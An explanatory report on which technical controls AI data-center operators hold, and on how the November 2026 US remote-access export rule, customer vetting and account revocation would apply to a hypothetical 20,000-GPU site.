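# Revoking access, tracking workloads and restricting compute in large AI data centers: what is technically feasible today

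## What controls a large AI data center has and who holds them

An AI data center houses computers that train and run AI models. The operator, the organization that runs the machines, can remotely grant and withdraw access, start and stop work, and measure and limit each user's consumption. Operators developed these controls to bill customers, maintain the hardware and keep intruders out. Governments and researchers have since proposed using them for regulation, for instance to cut off a company under sanctions or to keep a training run below a legal limit. Whether that would work depends on which control the task needs and who holds it, because operators hand several controls over to the customers who rent the machines.

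### Chips, servers and clusters

GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the computing in a large AI data center. A GPU has many small cores that carry out simple calculations in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications that make up most AI computation. Here the term also covers Google's TPUs and other chips built for the same arithmetic. A server is one computer, typically with eight GPUs alongside ordinary processors, storage and network cards. A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for them to work on one job together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) distinguishes AI data centers from other kinds by their large number of GPUs and the speed at which those GPUs can communicate.

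A workload is any computing task that runs on this hardware. The two that matter most for regulation are training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Training a leading model takes a very large cluster. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 24,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with about 16,000 in use at a time, according to *CoreWeave*, a review of the operator of that name by Nanos, Nishball and Patel.

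The largest developers now have far more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and SpaceX's AI division had about 615,000. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines H100-equivalents by a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as roughly 2.3.

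### How developers and customers reach the hardware

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The owners do not always use it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, while SpaceX uses its data centers and also rents out part of them. The company that trains a model therefore often uses machines run by another company, under a contract that usually takes one of a few forms.

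In the simplest case, the operator uses the machines itself, as Google and Meta do for much of their AI work, so there is no contract.

An operator can also rent out whole physical servers, called bare metal, on which the customer controls the operating system. Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ* describes each of these servers as reserved for one customer, with no Oracle software on it.

Other customers rent virtual machines or a managed cluster, and the operator keeps control of the lower layers of software. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but runs on top of a hypervisor, a program that divides up the physical server and keeps its users apart. In a managed cluster, the operator also runs the scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes. Customers submit jobs to the scheduler, which decides when and on which servers each job runs.

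Finally, a customer may have no access to a server and just send requests over the internet to a model that someone else runs. Verda's *Shared Responsibility Model* lists a range of services from bare metal to hosted models of this kind.

The biggest AI developers tend to prefer bare metal. Lambda, an operator, reports that its largest customers chose it because frontier labs wanted predictable hardware and direct control of firmware, the low-level software inside devices, and because the largest AI organizations already run their own clouds. Lambda sells bare metal, but Nanos and colleagues also report that practically all of CoreWeave's customers take whole machines, so the company has no need to divide them up. Two competitors, Nebius and Crusoe, don't split their GPU servers either, but they still use virtual machines because these are quicker to set up and easier to isolate.

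The reference site is a hypothetical data center with 20,000 H100 GPUs, eight per server, in 2,500 servers. Customer A rents 12,000 GPUs (1,500 servers) as bare metal. Customer B uses 6,000 (750 servers) through the operator's scheduler, and Customer C uses 2,000 (250 servers) through virtual machines. The site is a little smaller than Meta's Llama 3 cluster. It has about 1% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, so an order against a leading developer would probably have to cover many such sites.

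### The layers of control, from the power supply up

The lowest layer of control is the building's electricity. Circuit breakers can shut down a rack, a row or a whole hall regardless of what software is running there, but they cannot cut off one customer in a rack without cutting off the others. The operator controls this layer whatever form of access customers have, sometimes together with a landlord. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model*, for example, lists buildings, power and network among the company's own duties.

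Each server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that the operator reaches over its own network. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* says that on the DGX H100, an eight-GPU server, the controller can switch the machine on or off, restart it, read its sensors and list its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* says that the company's power management software also sets power limits on servers and GPUs through the controller. None of this depends on the server's operating system. Operators normally don't give customers access to the controller, but practice varies on bare metal. Nanos and colleagues report that some operators give customers direct access. CoreWeave blocks access to the controller from the server's operating system, and gives very large customers access only through a gateway to their own servers.

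Host software, meaning the operating system and any hypervisor, can start and stop individual programs or virtual machines and monitor GPU activity. On bare-metal servers, the customer controls all of this software. With virtual machines, the operator controls the hypervisor and the customer controls the guest operating system. In a managed Kubernetes cluster, NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns everything from the host operating system up to the orchestration software to the operator, and leaves the customer its own applications.

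The data center operator controls which servers can exchange data over the cluster network, even when customers rent bare metal servers. Operators use this control to keep customers apart, and could in principle use it to split or disconnect one customer's cluster. NICo, NVIDIA's open-source program for managing bare metal servers, sets up separate partitions on three networks: Ethernet, the InfiniBand links between servers and the NVLink connections between GPUs. On Ethernet, a network processor inside each server, with its own operating system, enforces the partitions. According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, the program manages that processor independently of whatever the customer runs on the host, and software on the processor checks for new instructions every 30 seconds. Partitioning is routine enough that NVIDIA offers preset InfiniBand security profiles for bare metal clouds.

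The scheduler is the lowest layer that handles jobs. It can delay a job, cancel it, or refuse it when the customer has reached a quota set in software. CoreWeave sells two services with a scheduler it manages and a third, bare metal, without one. Bare metal customers who want a scheduler install and run their own.

The customer's account is the level of control above the scheduler. The operator's systems use it to record who the customer is, what it has rented and what it owes. The operator can close the account or refuse new requests from it. The customer decides which of its staff may use the account, and can start, stop or give up machines through it.

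The model service is the program that passes users' requests to a model. It can refuse one user, or withdraw one model while the GPUs continue other work. Whoever runs the model controls this layer. If customer A sells access to a chatbot from its 1,500 servers, A rather than the site operator controls the chatbot's model service.

The usual holders of each control are listed below, though contracts differ. A "model host" is the company that runs a model for others, which may be the data center's operator or one of the operator's customers.

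| Layer | Operator's own use | Bare metal (customer A) | Managed cluster (customer B) | Virtual machines (customer C) | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building power | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Management controller | Operator | Operator, sometimes shared with customer | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Host software | Operator | Customer | Operator | Operator outside the virtual machine, customer inside | Model host, or the operator it rents from |
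| Cluster network | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Scheduler | Operator | Customer | Operator | Usually customer | Model host, or the operator it rents from |
| Account | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Model host |
| Model service | Operator | Customer | Customer | Customer | Model host |

### Why the operator sees least of customer A

On bare metal, the operator gives up control of the host software and the scheduler, the two layers where jobs are visible. NVIDIA's *Scope and Boundaries* states that NICo runs no software inside the server's operating system while a customer is using it. NICo checks the server's integrity when the machine arrives and again between customers, but not continuously. NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* states that these checks are off by default.

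The operator of the reference site still has telemetry on customer A from outside the operating system: temperature, fan speed, power draw, the list of hardware, and network data. It also knows how many servers A has rented and for how long. Data on how busy each GPU is would be more informative, but Heim and colleagues class this as difficult to collect for bare metal services.

Suppose the operator is ordered to stop one training run that occupies 4,000 GPUs. If the run belongs to customer B, the operator can find the job in its scheduler and cancel it. If it belongs to customer A, the operator has no list of jobs. It could ask A, try to work out from network traffic which 500 servers are cooperating, or switch off all 1,500 of A's servers, which would also stop A's other work. The operator can shut down A's servers as readily as any other customer's, provided it still controls the management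 controllers and the network.

Customer C falls in between. The operator can stop any of C's virtual machines separately but does not normally know what runs inside them. This is partly because of contract and custom. Heim and colleagues note that operators do not look into customers' data without permission unless they must to maintain the cluster or obey the law.

When the operator uses the machines itself, it controls every layer and can see everything. A regulator would then have to rely on the company to enforce restrictions on itself. Heim and colleagues warn of an incentive to collude in such cases and suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection.

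### What AI governance asks of these controls

Proposals for governing AI through computing power make five demands on a data center:

- cut off a party, such as a company that has broken the rules;
- stop a particular model from running;
- cap the amount of compute that someone may use;
- know what is being run, at least to the extent of telling training from other work;
- prove all this to an outsider.

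Papers emphasize different controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for ceilings on computing operations and "model locking" in hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists thresholds for training compute, kill-switches, limits on the links between chips, and outside measurements of what a data center is doing. It also mentions software monitoring but warns that this may be easier to subvert. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) requires that an external observer be able to confirm that an operator is not running prohibited workloads.

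Such demands are easier to write into a policy than to meet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes the main policy instruments for assuming technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

### The verdict of 2024

Heim and colleagues had by then made a broad assessment of what operators could do with the tools they already had. They proposed that operators act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers and report suspicious transactions. They reached these verdicts:

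| Task | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues | Demand it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Highly feasible; operators already did it | Know what is being run |
| Verifying identity | Likely feasible for large customers, with a rigorous process | Cut off a party |
| Cutting off an account | Highly feasible and in wide use | Cut off a party |
| Stopping a particular model | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data | Stop a model |
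| Compute accounting (estimating how many operations a customer or workload has used) | Feasible for large-scale training and inference | Cap compute |
| Workload classification (inferring the kind of task from outside signs) | Likely feasible for large-scale training and inference | Know what is being run |
| Detailed verification, for instance of the training data | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data | Know what is being run; prove it |
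| Securing the infrastructure | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, not against well-resourced experts | Supports all five |

The assessment rested partly on interviews with six commercial operators, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and partly on public material such as privacy policies. This is reasonable evidence of what data operators collect but weaker evidence that they can classify workloads, because an operator with the right data may still fail to recognize a workload that a customer has disguised. Heim and colleagues identified this as an open problem.

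Heim and colleagues qualified both negative findings. They thought that technical work might make it possible to stop a particular model, and that confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide code and data even from the operator, might let customers prove facts about a workload without revealing the rest. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, so their finding on models concerns operators who rent out hardware to others. A company that runs its own model service controls the top layer and can withdraw a model from that service.

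The assessment by Heim and colleagues has no separate row for proof to an outsider. Their scheme relies mostly on the operator reporting honestly on its customers, and they treat an operator that is also the developer as a separate challenge. A later paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), addresses that case directly. It considers evasion both by a cloud customer, which controls only its own software, and by a hardware operator that wants to hide training from a regulator. The operator is in theory harder to monitor because it owns the machines that would produce the evidence.

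## Working out which customers and chips an order covers

An order to restrict a data center usually begins with a legal description, such as "companies headquartered in country X". The operator's systems instead record account numbers, virtual machines and serial numbers, which the operator has to match to the description before it can use any of its controls. This may take minutes if the order names a company, but if it describes a class of companies, the operator must first find out which of its customers belong to that class.

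### From a legal description to a list of machines

The operator can start with the contract, which names the legal entity that rents the machines. The billing record shows who pays, which may be another company. Either may be a local subsidiary, so the operator learns little from a contract with a Singapore company about the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. To find the parent, the operator needs company registers, the customer's declarations and records of beneficial ownership, which name the people who ultimately own or control a company.

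Sign-in data show which users log in, when, and from which internet addresses. They are weak evidence of where a company has its headquarters, because employees may work or travel abroad. An engineer at a Shanghai company, for example, can sign in from Singapore. The data are more useful as a warning. If nearly all the staff of an apparently local customer log in from another country during office hours there, the operator has good reason to ask who they work for.

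Once the operator knows which accounts belong to a covered company, it can usually find the machines. Its inventory lists the model, serial number and location of each server, and the management controllers can confirm which GPUs are inside. At the reference site, customer A's contract covers 1,500 particular servers, so that list rarely changes. Customer B's jobs may run on different servers from day to day, so the operator has to check the scheduler to see which ones B is using. For customer C, the operator's virtualization software records which physical server hosts each virtual machine. An inventory can be wrong about where a chip is, which NVIDIA's location checks are meant to address, but most of the difficulty is in identifying the customer.

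### The US rule on remote access

Since November 2026, many data centers abroad have in practice had to do this matching because of US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had for years restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives two examples: INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. Both arrangements were legal at the time. According to the IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, China reportedly rents computing power equivalent to 670,000 H100s, enough to raise its total supply by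 about 60%.

BIS published an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. Its main provision is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations. A supplier now needs a license to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The same applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within one.

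The companies in question, called "covered companies" below, are those headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, and those whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered. BIS had already taken the same view of direct chip sales in its guidance of May 31, 2026 (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

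The data center may be anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that chips installed in a US facility have never been exported, so the section does not apply to them. It does not matter who runs a foreign site, and US-headquartered operators get no exception, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

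### Counting to 12 million

The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. The rate is doubled because each operation consists of one multiplication and one addition. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, the rate halves and the number of bits doubles, so the TPP is the same.

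Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96. The 758th H100 therefore crosses the threshold, and 95 servers of eight are enough. Newer chips reach it in much smaller numbers, as National Law Review's estimates show:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
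| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Three of the B300 racks come to about 11.7 million, just under the threshold. With a slightly higher figure for the chip's peak speed, three racks would reach it.

Customer C's 2,000 H100s at the reference site total 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold that applies if C is a covered company and the site is outside the United States. B's 6,000 H100s total 95 million TPP, and A's 12,000 total 190 million. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, they totaled about seven times the threshold, and the chips in Tencent's deal totaled 45 times the threshold.

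The threshold is low by the standards of the largest AI developers. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 21 times as many H100s as it takes to exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A covered company could rent 757 H100s for a year and stay below it, while another that rented 2,000 for a week would exceed it despite using about a twentieth of the GPU-hours. An operator could use quotas to keep its covered customers below the threshold.

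The operator would have to keep the customers' combined access under the threshold. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the total access that covered companies receive at the data center, so two such customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. BIS also adds up access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so moving half of C's virtual machines to a connected site would not change the count.

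### Intermediaries and chips already installed

The rule can apply even when the covered company is not the operator's own customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble, in which BIS extends the license requirement to a data center whose customer trains AI models for a covered company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Suppose customer A, a developer whose headquarters and parent are both in France, uses its 1,500 servers to fine-tune a model for a Chinese bank. This arrangement could still bring the site under the rule. The operator would have to ask A whom the model is for, because it cannot see A's jobs on bare metal and has no contract with the bank.

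The rule also applies to chips that reached the data center lawfully. If the operator starts using them to give covered companies access above the threshold, BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, which requires a license. WilmerHale note that an operator may have to obtain the license even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients of this requirement in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

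Data centers that were already providing this much access before the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they wish to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case, so an operator that applies in February may not get its license in time. The penalty Morrison Foerster quotes is that operators may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to those that buy new chips every year. BIS had been more lenient in May. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reported that the guidance then let bona fide data centers keep using their chips until further notice.

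An older provision, section 744.23, may matter more to customers who take up most of a site. Since 2023 it has required a license for chips exported "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. BIS now says this has always included exports on behalf of a remote user with more than 50% of a data center's computing power. Customer A has 60% of the reference site. If A is Chinese and the operator imported the chips to serve it, the original shipment may have broken the law, even though no chips went to China. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves. B, with 30%, and C, with 10%, fall below the 50% threshold.

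Section 744.24 has one exclusion. It applies when a data center gives covered companies computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to a shop's customers, and the supplier files a report with BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exclusion therefore depends on what the GPUs are used for, and an operator that rents out bare metal would largely have to rely on what the customer tells it.

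### The checks that BIS expects

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but in export law this includes being aware that the use is highly probable. BIS expects suppliers to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and to be able to hand it over. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the problem before going ahead.

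An operator abroad may not deal directly with BIS, but it will have trouble buying chips if it cannot describe its customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions an operator should be able to answer, including who signed the contract, who benefits from the computing, where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, whether an intermediary is involved, and whether the use has changed since installation.

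The checks are wider than the license requirement. The requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, whereas the checks must establish whether people or companies in the embargoed countries have direct or indirect "ownership or control" of a customer. Someone can control a company without owning most of it, through voting rights or a contract, for example. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control. Read strictly, the checks would require an operator to record a Chinese investor's 5% stake in a Korean customer, though that stake would hardly make the investor a parent.

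BIS has used a clearer test elsewhere. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which it suspended that November, extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they owned a stake of 50% or more. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* summarizes this as a test of ownership, not control. An operator can easily apply a percentage threshold if it can identify the shareholders, but a blacklisted company could avoid the restrictions by selling its stake down to 49%. BIS says the new rule considers both ownership and control in order to catch restructurings and spin-offs.

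Some operators will have practice at checking customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the US government was already imposing know-your-customer conditions on particular deals. BIS's January 2026 terms for selling some advanced chips to China also required buyers to screen their remote users, according to the Federal Register notice.

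BIS will also receive more data on the chips. Under a separate part of the November rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report to BIS every month. The reports must give details including each product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination and the parties' ultimate parents (full list in National Law Review, 2026). BIS could compare these reports with an operator's inventory and ask about any missing chips.

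### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS had long taken the opposite view, treating cloud computing as a service outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed new legislation to regulate it.

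The rule's origin is also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement's wording suggests that BIS had reservations, although who drafted a rule does not settle whether it is lawful.

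The best argument for the rule is that most of it still regulates goods. A supplier needs the license when it ships a chip, and export controls have often depended on what the buyer will do with the item. Tan, writing six months before the rule, thought that BIS could already restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to chip exports. The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed, where the supposed transfer is a change of customer and no hardware changes hands. It is weakest for the 90-day licenses. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified the prohibition such a license would lift. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". A court could uphold the license requirement for chip sales and still reject the requirement for installed chips, the 90-day licenses, or both.

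The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Republican senators McCormick and Cotton and Democratic senators Wyden and Coons back a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law by November 18, 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

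The two versions of the bill would cover different customers. The Senate version covers only "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing resources. IAPS warn that a company could avoid it by training its model on a managed platform instead of bare metal, and recommend adding managed platforms. At the reference site, the Senate version would probably cover A and C, but might not cover B, which uses a managed cluster. The House version appears to also cover software that people use over the internet, which could give BIS power over access to AI models of the kind it restricted in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

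Both the bill's supporters and its critics expect it to cover data centers inside the United States, which the November rule does not. Until such a law takes effect, a covered company that loses access to GPUs in Malaysia can try to rent them in Texas.

### How customers escape identification

INF Tech and Tencent were breaking no rule, so they had no reason to hide. Their cases are good evidence of demand, but not of how well operators would recognize a customer that was hiding its identity. Tan names three ways a renter could hide: using shell companies to conceal its owners, using virtual private networks to mask its internet addresses, and splitting a training run across several clusters.

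A shell company exists on paper but does little or no business. The operator may find a recently registered firm with a local director and no sign of the real owner, and in many countries the company register will not identify that owner. Large orders are harder to disguise, however, because a firm with no products, staff or revenue will struggle to explain why it needs 95 servers and how it will pay for them. This supports Heim and colleagues' conclusion about verifying large customers.

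Resellers are harder because they have a legitimate reason to rent more GPUs than they use. Suppose customer B rents 6,000 GPUs and sublets 1,000 of them to a covered company. The contract, the payments and perhaps the sign-in records all identify B as the customer. The rule covers such indirect access, but the operator will learn of it only if B discloses it or the operator notices something odd. The operator's contract can require B to identify its own customers and get permission before subletting. The operator then relies on B's checks, and if B's customer also resells, on that customer's checks too.

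A customer might also open several accounts. Eight accounts with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though each looks small. Shared payment details, staff or internet addresses may reveal that the accounts belong to one customer. Network connections may also reveal this. Training one model on all 800 GPUs requires the accounts' servers to exchange data quickly, so the operator, which controls the cluster network, must connect them. A customer that runs eight separate jobs does not need that connection, so the operator is less likely to notice.

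If the accounts are with different operators, no operator can see the total. A covered company could rent 700 H100s from each of five competitors' data centers. The rule's definition of linked data centers is aimed at sites that work as a unified whole, so these five probably don't count as linked just because they share a customer. Only a body that collected reports from all five operators, with companies identified the same way in each report, could add up the 3,500 GPUs.

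If an operator lets customers start machines within minutes of entering a card number, a short rental can end before anyone has looked up the customer's shareholders. Operators can address this by checking customers before granting access and limiting unverified accounts to a few GPUs. But Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, which is ample time to establish who they are.

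### The case for know-your-customer duties, and the objections

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require such checks of companies that rent out computing power. They took the idea from the "know your customer" rules for banks. They argued mainly that control over rented computing power can be more precise than control over chip sales. A seller has little influence over a chip after delivery, whereas an operator can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. They wanted a threshold that the government could adjust, so that the checks would cover developers of the most advanced models but not smaller customers.

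One objection is the cost of vetting customers. The Government Accountability Office has found BIS stretched by hardware controls alone, so most of the vetting would fall to operators. Tan warns that the expense could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. Vetting only customers above a size threshold would meet part of this objection. The smallest order that exceeds the US limit is 334 B200s, which would bring in about $27 million at the price Tencent paid. Looking into the ownership of a customer that size should cost a tiny fraction of that. Chinese suppliers are also short of AI chips to export, so for now foreign data centers have limited scope to switch. But this reasoning applies only to vetting the operator's direct customers. To find out whom each of those customers trains models for, and who uses the results, an operator would need a much larger compliance staff, with no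 clear point at which to stop checking.

An operator can verify a customer's parent company without reading the customer's code or data, so an ownership check need not reveal what customers are doing, which they want to keep private. The check does create a file of sensitive business information, and under the November rule the operator may have to share some of it with a chip supplier as well as the government. Customers with no connection to the embargoed countries would also have to disclose their owners, because the operator cannot otherwise rule out a connection.

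Tan suggests concentrating the strictest checks on companies already on the US blacklist and their affiliates, and starting an audit when a renter's computing power passes a set threshold. Restrictions could apply only to chips barred from export, which would spare customers who rent ordinary machines for storage or video streaming. This would be cheaper and less intrusive than checking everyone, but easier to evade, because a covered company could avoid both the strict checks and an audit by using an unlisted shell and staying below the threshold at each operator.

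## Cutting off a customer's access

Once an operator knows which accounts belong to the company named in an order, it can start closing them. Cloud providers routinely do this to customers who don't pay or who break the terms of service. But complying with an order about GPUs usually takes more than locking the customer out, because a customer that can no longer sign in may still have machines running, or may already have copied out the model that the regulator wanted to keep from it.

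### Closing an account step by step

People sign in to a cloud with passwords, while programs use keys, which are long secret strings of characters. The operator has to disable both for everyone who works for the customer. Google Cloud groups a customer's machines and data into projects. Disabling one owner's account does not suspend a project that has another active owner, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. Google would have to suspend the project itself or the billing account that pays for it.

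A deleted key can keep working for a while because the deletion has to reach servers around the world. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials at the security firm Aikido in which Google's API keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Keys for service accounts, which belong to programs, stopped working within about five seconds, so the longer delay is not inevitable. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug in May 2026.

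Temporary credentials can last longer still. A user or program that signs in receives a token, a temporary pass that it presents with each request, and the token can keep working after the password or key behind it is cancelled. Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues tokens that last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer chooses. Google Cloud has the same limits for service accounts. Microsoft's tokens also last an hour by default. They last up to 28 hours under Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, a system that can cancel them within about 15 minutes. That system mainly covers office software such as Exchange and Teams, so it is little help with rented servers.

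AWS and Google both have ways to avoid the wait. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how an administrator can add a rule that rejects every session begun before a chosen moment. Anyone who signs in later gets a valid session, so the administrator must also block sign-in. Google cannot revoke a service account's tokens, but disabling the account makes them useless. Changes to Google's access rules typically take two minutes to spread and can take seven minutes or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*.

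Those tools are for customers whose credentials have leaked. An operator can instead cut off a customer entirely by having its own systems reject every request from the account, regardless of the token used.

A few minutes can be enough for the customer to copy its model elsewhere. A model the size of Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which can be copied in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the order is meant to keep a model from the customer, the operator should block outgoing traffic before disabling sign-in, because a failed sign-in warns the customer.

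The operator also has to refuse requests for new machines before it stops the existing ones, because many customers run software that automatically replaces any machine that fails.

Revoking credentials does not stop a program that is already running. A training job doesn't need credentials to do its calculations, though it may fail the next time it tries to read from or save to cloud storage. The operator also has to stop the machines, and the big cloud providers differ in whether suspending a customer does this automatically. The table draws on Google Cloud's guidelines, Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* (Azure is Microsoft's cloud) and AWS's instructions to suspended customers.

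| | Google Cloud, suspended project | Azure, disabled subscription | AWS, suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running machines | Google shuts them down | Microsoft shuts down virtual machines and frees their hardware | Accounts conflict |
| Stored data | Customer must appeal to regain access | Customer can read but not change it | Customer loses access |
| Deletion | Google marks the project for deletion after nine months and deletes it about 30 days later | Microsoft deletes the subscription after 1 to 90 days, depending on its type | AWS closes the account after 30 days and can delete its content 60 days after that |

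There is little evidence about what happens to running machines when AWS suspends an account. Answering *do aws still charge if your account is suspended* on AWS's forum, David C wrote that AWS does not immediately terminate them and keeps charging for them. A customer who lost access over unpaid bills found the machines stopped but intact and the databases gone, according to *Have you ever wondered what happens to your AWS resources*. An operator carrying out an order would do better to stop each machine explicitly and check that it has stopped. Even closing an account, which is more final than suspending it, can take AWS several hours across all regions and services.

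Azure's treatment of data is better suited to unpaid bills than to security orders. The customer can apparently still copy its model out of read-only storage, and Microsoft lets the customer delete resources that might be evidence. Automatic deletion could also destroy data that is still needed, because an investigation or appeal can easily last longer than 90 days. A regulator's order should therefore specify whether the operator must keep the data, who may read it in the meantime, and when the operator may delete it.

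A customer may also have reserved GPUs for months or years. AWS keeps billing for a reservation after the account closes, until the reservation expires. An operator that cuts off a large customer needs a contract that settles who pays for the idle GPUs and whether the operator may rent them to someone else. If it does, it may have no servers to give back to a customer that wins its appeal.

### Customers A, B and C

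Customer C is the easiest to remove from the reference site. The operator blocks C's account, then ends C's virtual machines through the hypervisor. The operator does not need C's passwords to do this, and C cannot prevent it from inside a virtual machine.

The operator can close customer B's access to the scheduler and refuse new jobs. Jobs that B has already submitted stay in the queue or keep running until the operator cancels them. B's staff may also have open sessions on the servers they submit jobs from, and the operator has to end those sessions separately.

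Customer A is harder. Its engineers log in with passwords and keys stored in A's own operating systems, out of the operator's reach. Closing A's account stops A from renting more servers through it, but A's engineers can still connect directly to the servers they have. The operator has to reclaim the machines from outside:

1. It uses the network to cut the servers off from the internet and from shared storage.
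2. It withdraws any access A has to the management controllers, so that A cannot switch the servers back on.
3. It switches the servers off.
4. It restarts them with its own software, keeps or wipes the disks, and checks the firmware before another customer moves in.

The first step can be quick with software such as NVIDIA's NICo. But a training run could continue after this step if its data is on the servers' own disks, because the servers can still reach one another. A could not collect the result.

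The third step is more disruptive for A than for C. When AWS ends a virtual machine, it sends a signal equivalent to pressing the power button, and the operating system closes its programs in order. Bare-metal servers with x86 processors, the most common kind, do not support this kind of shutdown, according to AWS's *How instance termination works*. A would lose any unsaved data.

The last step takes the most work. A has had deep access to the machines and may have altered their firmware, so an operator that uses NICo should turn on its optional integrity checks. If A encrypted its disks with its own keys, the operator can preserve the disks for an investigator but cannot read them.

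### Microsoft and Unit 8200

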